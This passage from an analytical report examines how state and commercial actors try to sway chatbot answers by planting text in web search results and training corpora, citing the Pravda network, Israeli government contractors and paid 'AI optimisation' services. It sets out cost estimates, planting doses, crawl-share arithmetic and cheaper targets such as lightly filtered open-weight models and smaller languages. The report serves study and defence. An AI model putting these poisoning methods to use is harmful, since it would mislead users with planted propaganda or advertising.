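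Removing a page from search is quick but not instant. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after the eleventh day, and Doubao was still citing the invented concept when the test ended four days later, presumably from stored copies. Blocking a domain works well against websites that exist only for propaganda, such as those in the Pravda network, but poorly for Reddit. In the Cornell Tech simulation, Zhang and colleagues could stop the planted comments by excluding all user-written pages, but the agents' reports got worse.

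A developer who finds planted text in a training corpus can leave it out of the next model's training data. The developer can also train a model it still controls to give a particular correct answer, but only if someone has noticed the wrong one. Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Russian propaganda: seeding or data voids

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. It attributed this to deliberate seeding, in which the network floods the web with its claims so that chatbots absorb them through training or search. Others call this "LLM grooming".

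In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test the following month and found far less. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | Based on 15 of the network's false claims | 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on details found only in Pravda stories |
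| Answers that supported a false claim | About 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |

The critics say that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or its rules for classifying answers, chose obscure questions to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and counted some answers even though they had flagged a claim as disinformation. The obscure questions can't explain the whole gap between the two studies' rates. Alyukov and colleagues used five of NewsGuard's prompts, which produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those prompts, the rate for them would have been 13%. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of claims and chatbots, the way answers were classified, or changes companies made after NewsGuard's report attracted attention.

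Only 34 of the 416 answers linked to a Pravda site, and nearly all of those came from Copilot. Of the 34, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 were responses to prompts about details from Pravda stories. None were responses to prompts about the three widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have shown up across all kinds of prompts, so this pattern points to data voids, where a chatbot finds little else to cite.

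That inference is weaker than it looks, because planted text should also do best where there is little competing evidence, whether it works through search or training. Both explanations predict links on the obscure claims and few on the famous ones. Both can also be true, since a propagandist can fill a void on purpose, as Guerra and colleagues later did 56 times, and the absence of good sources then explains why it worked. The audit is better evidence of how much planted text users are likely to see. A person who asks about a well-covered claim will probably get a correct answer, and only four of the 416 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

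### Telling training from search

Neither audit can establish how the false claims reached the chatbots, because both tested finished chatbots rather than comparing the same model with search on and off. A link to a Pravda page shows that the chatbot retrieved it, but the model might have given the same answer without it. A missing link doesn't prove that the model learned the claim in training, since Gemini used planted material without citing it in five of the answers that Guerra and colleagues collected.

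Going by the smaller audit's percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, but Copilot supplied almost all the Pravda links. Most of the false answers therefore showed no visible sign of the Pravda network. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them through search without citing the source, or guessed.

A new post takes months to reach a chatbot through training, so a chatbot that repeats a week-old post must have found it through search. This rules out training for the invented concept and the 56 data voids, but not for the Pravda audits, which used claims already in circulation. Common Crawl had saved almost nothing from the network's English-language site by late 2024, so training is an unlikely explanation for most of what the auditors saw the next spring. However, the companies' own crawlers may have collected more, and models could also have learned the same claims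 from the Russian state media that the network copies.

A proper test would compare four conditions.

| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained before the text appeared | Baseline | Effect of search |
| Model trained after the text appeared | Effect of training | Both effects together |

Successive models differ in many ways besides the planted text, so the test would also need similar false claims that nobody had planted. If the newer model accepted the planted claims more often than the older one did, but not the unplanted ones, training would be the likely cause. The fourth condition could show whether the effects reinforce each other. For example, a model might give a page more weight when it agrees with what the model learned in training.

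### When training influence is still worth buying

Influencing training is most useful where chatbots answer without searching. People use downloaded models offline, software companies build products with search turned off, and a chatbot that can search may still answer from its training alone. Suppose a search campaign changes 30% of the answers that use search, and a training campaign changes 3% of those that don't. Both figures are optimistic guesses for a little-known subject, based on the results above.

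| Share of answers that use search | All answers changed by the search campaign | All answers changed by the training campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 6% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 2.9% |

The two campaigns change the same number of answers when about 9% of answers use search, and the search campaign still costs hundreds of times less. A seller of a new kettle therefore has little reason to pay separately to influence the model's training. If the search campaign changed only 3% of the answers it could reach, as might happen on a subject that many good pages already cover, the two campaigns would change the same number of answers when half of answers used search.

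Chatbots probably search least on subjects they have seen many times in training, such as the boiling point of water, and those are also the subjects on which training influence costs the most. Search is cheapest to influence on new and obscure subjects, which a chatbot has to look up. A small budget could also buy training influence on those subjects, but because influencing search is cheaper, most of the remaining demand for training influence is on well-known subjects, where it is expensive.

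Secrecy is another reason to choose training. When a chatbot cites a planted page, any reader, including a journalist or rival, can open it and may be able to trace it to its publisher. An answer from the model's memory doesn't link to a source. A government that wants to hide its role might pay more and wait a long time for that secrecy, while an advertiser usually wants people to visit its page.

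Campaigns aimed at search also put text into training data at no extra cost, because crawlers can collect the same pages. One small campaign adds a negligible amount. If a tenth of the 13 posts in the $14 purchase survived filtering, they would add about one document, while a new product probably needs at least a thousand. But thousands of companies may be buying such posts, and together they could add a lot of promotional text to future corpora. In a crowded market, much of it would cancel out because each firm's posts compete with its rivals' posts. The only company promoting an obscure product could gain some training influence as a by-product.

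## Who can afford it

Anyone who wants more influence on training than they get as a by-product has to pay for it directly. The cost depends mainly on how much other text the campaign must outweigh.

### Three budgets

The table gives low, middle and high cost estimates for three campaigns. Each campaign publishes on its own cheap websites and pays 42 cents for each distinct page that a crawler saves over a year. The fixed cost is staff time at $50 an hour. The hours are guesses, from ten for the smallest campaign to 100,000 for the largest.

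| Case | Documents needed (N) | Saved pages that pass the filters | Pages a crawler must save | Staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product, low | 1,000 | 30% | 3,300 | $500 | $1,900 |
| New product, middle | 3,000 | 10% | 30,000 | $2,000 | $14,600 |
| New product, high | 10,000 | 4% | 250,000 | $10,000 | $115,000 |
| Established brands, low | 10,000 | 30% | 33,000 | $10,000 | $24,000 |
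| Established brands, middle | 100,000 | 10% | 1 million | $50,000 | $470,000 |
| Established brands, high | 1 million | 4% | 25 million | $500,000 | $11 million |
| Well-known fact, low | 1 million | 30% | 3.3 million | $100,000 | $1.5 million |
| Well-known fact, middle | 3 million | 10% | 30 million | $500,000 | $13.1 million |
| Well-known fact, high | 20 million | 4% | 500 million | $5 million | $215 million |

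For the new product, N covers the working range from the experiments. For the brands, the corpus holds 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 documents in favour of each of two rivals, and the campaign aims to give its own brand a probability of 75%. For the fact, a million documents state the true version. The low estimate assumes one campaign document for each of these, the middle estimate assumes three, and the high estimate assumes a dose of 0.1% of the corpus.

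The table leaves out the cost of writing the text because it would barely change the totals. Gpt-6-luna could write 500 million articles for about $140,000, less than a thousandth of the table's last total.

The 42-cent figure is based on crawlers saving 170 pages a year from a site, but they may save far fewer from a new one. At 50 pages a year, the website costs would more than triple. The totals also cover only the cost of changing the base model, and instruction tuning may remove most of that change.

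### A tenth of a crawl

The 0.1% dose shows most clearly where the money goes. If one published page in ten reaches the corpus, the arithmetic is:

10 trillion tokens × 0.1% = 10 billion planted tokens

10 billion ÷ 500 = 20 million included documents

20 million ÷ 10% = 200 million pages

200 million × 500 tokens × $0.50 per million tokens = $50,000

Many individuals could afford $50,000. But 200 million pages would equal 7.7% of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl, or 9.3% of its smaller August 2026 crawl. At the rate NewsGuard counted for 2024, the Pravda network would need more than fifty years to publish that many.

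Getting all the pages into a single crawl would take about 3.1 million new domains, at the August average of 65 pages per domain, and would cost $222 million. Spreading the pages over a year of crawls would reduce that to 1.2 million domains and $85 million, which is still 1,700 times the price of the text.

Even $85 million might not be enough, because the new pages would have to displace others from better-connected sites. The archive's engineers and the developers who use it would probably notice a million unknown domains arriving in one year.

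A government with a state broadcaster, a news agency and a few hundred embassy websites starts with an advantage because those domains are old, many other sites link to them, and the crawler already takes more pages from them. They are also easy to recognise, so a developer could exclude them with a short list.

### What $46.5 million bought

The best records of spending come from the United States, where the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires firms that work for foreign governments to file their contracts with the Justice Department. Two of Israel's contractors have filed contracts under the act and published websites that seem designed for chatbots.

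Sludge (2025) reported that Clock Tower X registered in September 2025 for a $6 million contract running to the end of that year. The firm belongs to Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 election campaign. The contract covered "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", but that was a small part of the job. According to Responsible Statecraft, at least 80% of the content had to suit young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, and the goal was at least 50 million impressions a month.

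The sums then grew quickly. In a June 2026 filing, Clock Tower X (2026) listed $4.5 million a month for "Digital Advertising" from April to October, or $31.5 million in all. The firm described its work as part of a nationwide campaign against antisemitism and gave no separate figure for chatbots. The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), which carries an investigation by the news site Drop Site, puts the whole contract at $46.5 million.

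That figure is a poor guide to the price of influencing a model, because millions of dollars went to a company running a mass texting campaign and to a firm led by a Republican strategist, according to The Intercept (2026). The part aimed at chatbots looks tiny by comparison. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) counted nine websites, and Drop Site counted hundreds of posts on them. At the prices used here, nine sites cost $648 a year, and 500 posts written by people at $7.50 each cost $3,750. Strategy, research and testing would add to that, but nobody outside the firm knows by how much.

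There is little evidence of an effect on training. Antipov (2026), in *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира*, a news report in Russian, says that Common Crawl captured the network's pages 912 times between January and June 2026. Some of these may be repeat captures of the same page. If a tenth survived filtering, about 90 documents would reach a training corpus, far fewer than it takes to change a model's answer about a new kettle, let alone about Gaza, one of the most heavily covered subjects of the decade.

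With live search, by contrast, Antipov reports that Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini all cited the sites in some tests. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using the material, but the team would not release data. When Axios reporters asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in wording taken from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them.

Drop Site's headline says the campaign is working, based on chatbot queries and training data that outside experts reviewed. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* goes further, saying Copilot and Gemini were successfully trained on the sites, but neither citations nor captures can establish that. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew helped build the sites, told Axios that the aim was to make information easier for AI systems to retrieve, which describes live search.

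### The Hanover Institute

The other contractor is Piro, a New York media company that works for Israel's government advertising agency through Havas Media Germany. Piro distributes the reports of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that began publishing on 6 August 2026. The site published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words in nine days, according to Antipov. Nearly every title was a question that someone might ask a chatbot, and no report had a named author. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the reports through a detector of machine-written text, which flagged 11 with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Such detectors make mistakes, but the pace of publication also suggests that the reports were machine-written.

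Press reports often give the price as $900,000 or $1 million. Piro itemised the $900,000 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), under the name "Digital Storytelling Pilot":

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Video production costs | $400,000 |
| Strategy, research and scriptwriting | $190,000 |
| Measurement and analytics | $100,000 |
| Distribution advice and evaluation | $95,000 |
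| Creative direction and oversight | $80,000 |
| Media consultation | $35,000 |

This budget is for a video campaign, with no mention of chatbots. The Jerusalem Post describes a second work order that fits the institute better. It dates from July 2026 and provides $100,000, in two monthly instalments, for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry. Two days later, a digital strategist registered as Piro's subcontractor for a flat fee of $50,000. The newspaper notes that the filings do not tie either work order exclusively to the institute, and that they record the contracts' value, which may differ from what Havas paid.

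The 560,000 words come to about 750,000 tokens. Generating them would cost about $37 with GPT-6 Astra and about 37 cents with gpt-6-luna, not counting any hidden reasoning or revision. If the second work order did pay for the institute, nearly all of the $100,000 went to people, planning and profit.

Nine days of output contain more tokens than the smallest dose that changed the answers of Graf and colleagues' largest model. But the reports cover dozens of questions, and if only a tenth of the reports passed a developer's filters, about a dozen would remain. The reports also don't all favor the same side. Israel's prime minister has promoted a theory about foreign funding of universities, and one report calls the evidence for it weak.

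Politico found ChatGPT citing the institute within a month of its site's launch, which is too soon for the model to have been trained on the site. When The Jerusalem Post asked chatbots whether the Israeli army is the most moral in the world, Perplexity relied heavily on the institute, Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok used no sources.

Publicity soon worked against the project. According to Antipov, by the end of August ChatGPT was finding several of the institute's reports through search, and its answers included warnings about the dispute over the institute's origin and funding. Crawlers also collect articles about the institute, so a model trained next year may learn more about who paid for the reports than about the claims in them.

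### Campaigns with no published budget

No budget for the Pravda network seems to be public, but we can estimate a rough minimum. Most of the roughly 3.6 million articles it published in 2024 were recycled, so somebody else had already paid for the writing. Translating 3.6 million articles of 500 tokens each would cost about $3,200 at 2026 prices, and running 150 websites would cost $10,800 a year. Sites that busy need better hosting. If the websites cost ten times as much, the total would be about $111,000 for the year, not including staff.

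The best-known campaign of this kind may therefore cost less than one percent of the Clock Tower X contract. It also left far more text in Common Crawl, including about 40,000 pages from its English site. If a tenth of those pages survived filtering, 4,000 would remain. It is unknown whether they have changed any model.

Commercial agencies publish their prices more often than their results. The services that Liu and colleagues found cost $29 to $2,500 a month. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, Piro sells brands a service called "AI Story Optimization", which includes scoring Reddit threads, video transcripts and review sites by how much they affect chatbots' answers. Chatbots can look up these sources, so customers are probably buying influence over search rather than over the models themselves.

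Volunteers pay the least. Some website owners who object to AI training run programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of machine-written nonsense, using sites they already have and working unpaid. Suppose crawlers save 170 pages a year from each of a thousand such owners, and a tenth of those pages pass the filters. The resulting 17,000 documents would be less than a millionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus. If general damage depends on the corrupt share of the text, as Halder and colleagues found, that is far too little to cause it.

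The same 17,000 documents would be more than enough to change a model's answer about a subject with little coverage, if all the volunteers made the same false claim about it. They would have to agree on the claim, though, and people who want to spoil a model have little reason to care about its answers on a single product, such as one kettle.

### What the buyer gets back

For a seller, the yearly return on a training campaign is roughly

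return = Q × s × Δ × b × v

Q is the number of relevant questions that people ask chatbots in a year, s is the share answered without a search, and Δ is the share of those answers that the campaign changes. A fraction b of the people who get a changed answer buy because of it, and v is the profit on each sale. The examples below use invented values for Q and v, and assume that s is 50%, Δ is 3% and b is 5%.

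| Buyer | Questions a year | Profit per sale | Extra sales a year | Return a year | Middle budget | Years to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed consultant | 500 | $5,000 | 0.4 | $1,900 | $14,600 | 8 |
| Small kettle maker | 100,000 | $10 | 75 | $750 | $14,600 | 19 |
| Large printer company | 10 million | $50 | 7,500 | $375,000 | $470,000 | 1.3 |

The consultant could break even within a year if the campaign costs $1,900, the low estimate, but could lose most of the money if the cost is closer to the middle estimate. The campaign makes no sense for the kettle maker at either price. Only the printer company has enough customers for a change of a few percentage points to cover the cost, and its figures overstate the return.

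Money spent on publishing the text takes a long time to earn back. A company that publishes pages to promote a printer may have replaced that printer by the time a model trained on the pages comes out.

The company also can't choose which model trains on its text. Several developers will crawl the same pages, each with its own filters, and the company won't learn which of them kept the text. If only one of three equally popular chatbots is trained on it, the return falls by two thirds and the company takes nearly four years to recover the cost.

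Then there is the risk of being caught. Fake customer reviews are illegal in many countries, and a rival can sue over false claims about its products. A consultant who invents praise may lose a few clients, while a large company has regulators, shareholders and journalists watching it, and 5,900 websites to explain. (That is how many the middle budget requires.)

The company could legally buy labelled articles on established sites, but 100,000 of them would cost $40 million at the earlier estimate of $400 per included article. It could instead publish accurate product information on its own website, which crawlers already visit, and make sure it isn't blocking them by accident. This won't supply 100,000 documents, but it costs almost nothing and may be enough for narrow questions that few other pages answer.

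States can afford far more. Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 to influence opinion in the United States, according to a Politico figure that Gizmodo quotes, and $1 billion worldwide. The middle estimate for changing a model's answer about a well-known fact is $13.1 million, less than either amount. At $4.20 per included document, the $31.5 million in Clock Tower X's June filing would pay for 7.5 million documents.

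The firm built about ten websites instead of the 440,000 that so many documents would need. It may have judged that live search and advertising give quicker results, which is probably true for a government trying to change opinion during a war. Publishing text for models to train on suits a more patient state, such as one that wants its version of a border dispute or a massacre to become the default answer over ten or twenty years. Such a state does not need to make a profit and can keep publishing through several generations of models.

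### Rivals who publish too

The printer company's calculation does not account for a response from its competitor. Suppose that 50,000 documents favour each of two brands, and that one firm publishes 100,000 more for $420,000. Its share of the favourable text rises from 50% to 75%. If the other firm does the same, each has spent $420,000 to return to 50%. To regain 75%, the first firm would need another 300,000 documents, which would cost $1.26 million.

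A standard model of contests, in which each side's share of the prize equals its share of the effort, shows where this might stop. Let A be the number of documents that already favour each brand, d the cost per included document, and V the extra profit from being recommended always rather than never. If the first firm plants x documents and the second plants y, the first earns

V × (A + x) / (2A + x + y) − d × x

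When both firms choose their best response to each other, each plants

x = V / 4d − A

or nothing, if that number is negative. With A at 50,000 and d at $4.20, planting pays only if V is above $840,000. At $2 million, each firm plants about 69,000 documents and spends $290,000, and the chatbot's recommendations stay exactly where they were.

If instruction tuning leaves a seventh of the effect, as it did for the largest of Graf and colleagues' models at the highest dose, V has to be seven times as high, or about $5.9 million, before either firm should start planting text. That threshold also rises in proportion to existing coverage, A, so old brands with hundreds of thousands of independent reviews have less reason to plant text than two newcomers do.

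Firms may not calculate whether the spending is worthwhile. A marketing department may spend the money because it hears that a competitor is "optimising for AI", and agencies have a strong incentive to mention competitors.

In politics, much of the text a government has to outweigh comes from people who aren't trying to change a model's answers. Newspapers, aid agencies and historians write about Gaza or Ukraine whether or not anyone plants text, so the amount grows every day at no extra cost to the government's opponents.

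### Customers who can't check the result

A shop can count clicks on an advertisement, but not how many answers changed because a model trained on its pages. To count those, it would need the training data or a copy of the model trained without those pages, and the developer publishes neither.

Contracts therefore reward results other than a change in a model's answers. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reports that Clock Tower X's performance depends on "sentiment movement" among the people its content reaches. Text messages and advertising could shift sentiment without changing any model. In the spring of 2026, 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier, but so much else happened that year that the rise doesn't show whether the campaign worked.

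When customers can't tell a service that works from one that doesn't, both can charge the same price. The growth of this market is therefore weak evidence that training campaigns succeed. Much of the reporting on the market relies on the claims of sellers, who benefit from seeming powerful.

### Where a small budget goes furthest

These doubts are strongest for famous brands and well-known facts, and weaker for subjects that hardly anyone has written about, such as a candidate for a town council or a company with forty employees. In those cases, a single angry person could afford the low estimate of $1,900, wouldn't need to make a profit, and might not care about the two-year wait. The attempt would still most likely have no measurable effect, but the target has no cheap way to find out whether it did or to respond.

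Changing an answer can also be affordable in a smaller language, even when the subject is well covered in English. Suppose a million English documents state a fact and only a thousand do so in the smaller language. Outnumbering those thousand three to one would take 3,000 documents and about $12,600 in website costs, compared with $12.6 million in English. This assumes that answers in a language depend mainly on text in that language. Models also carry over knowledge from English, so the real saving is probably smaller, and no experiment covered here measures it. DFRLab also expects Russian propaganda to have more effect in languages with less training text.

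*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets (2025)* concludes that training data may shift towards low-quality or polarised text when some news sites block crawlers and others don't. This would matter most in countries with only a few serious newspapers.

The cost also depends on which developer is targeted. DFRLab argues that smaller developers and those who release open-weight models are more likely to build on public crawls and less likely to filter them strictly. If a light filter kept half of the saved pages, a thousand included documents would cost $840 instead of $4,200. A rich company such as Meta runs its own filters even though it releases open weights. But a university group or start-up that trains a model for a language with few speakers may have neither the staff to inspect its corpus nor other text to replace what it removes.
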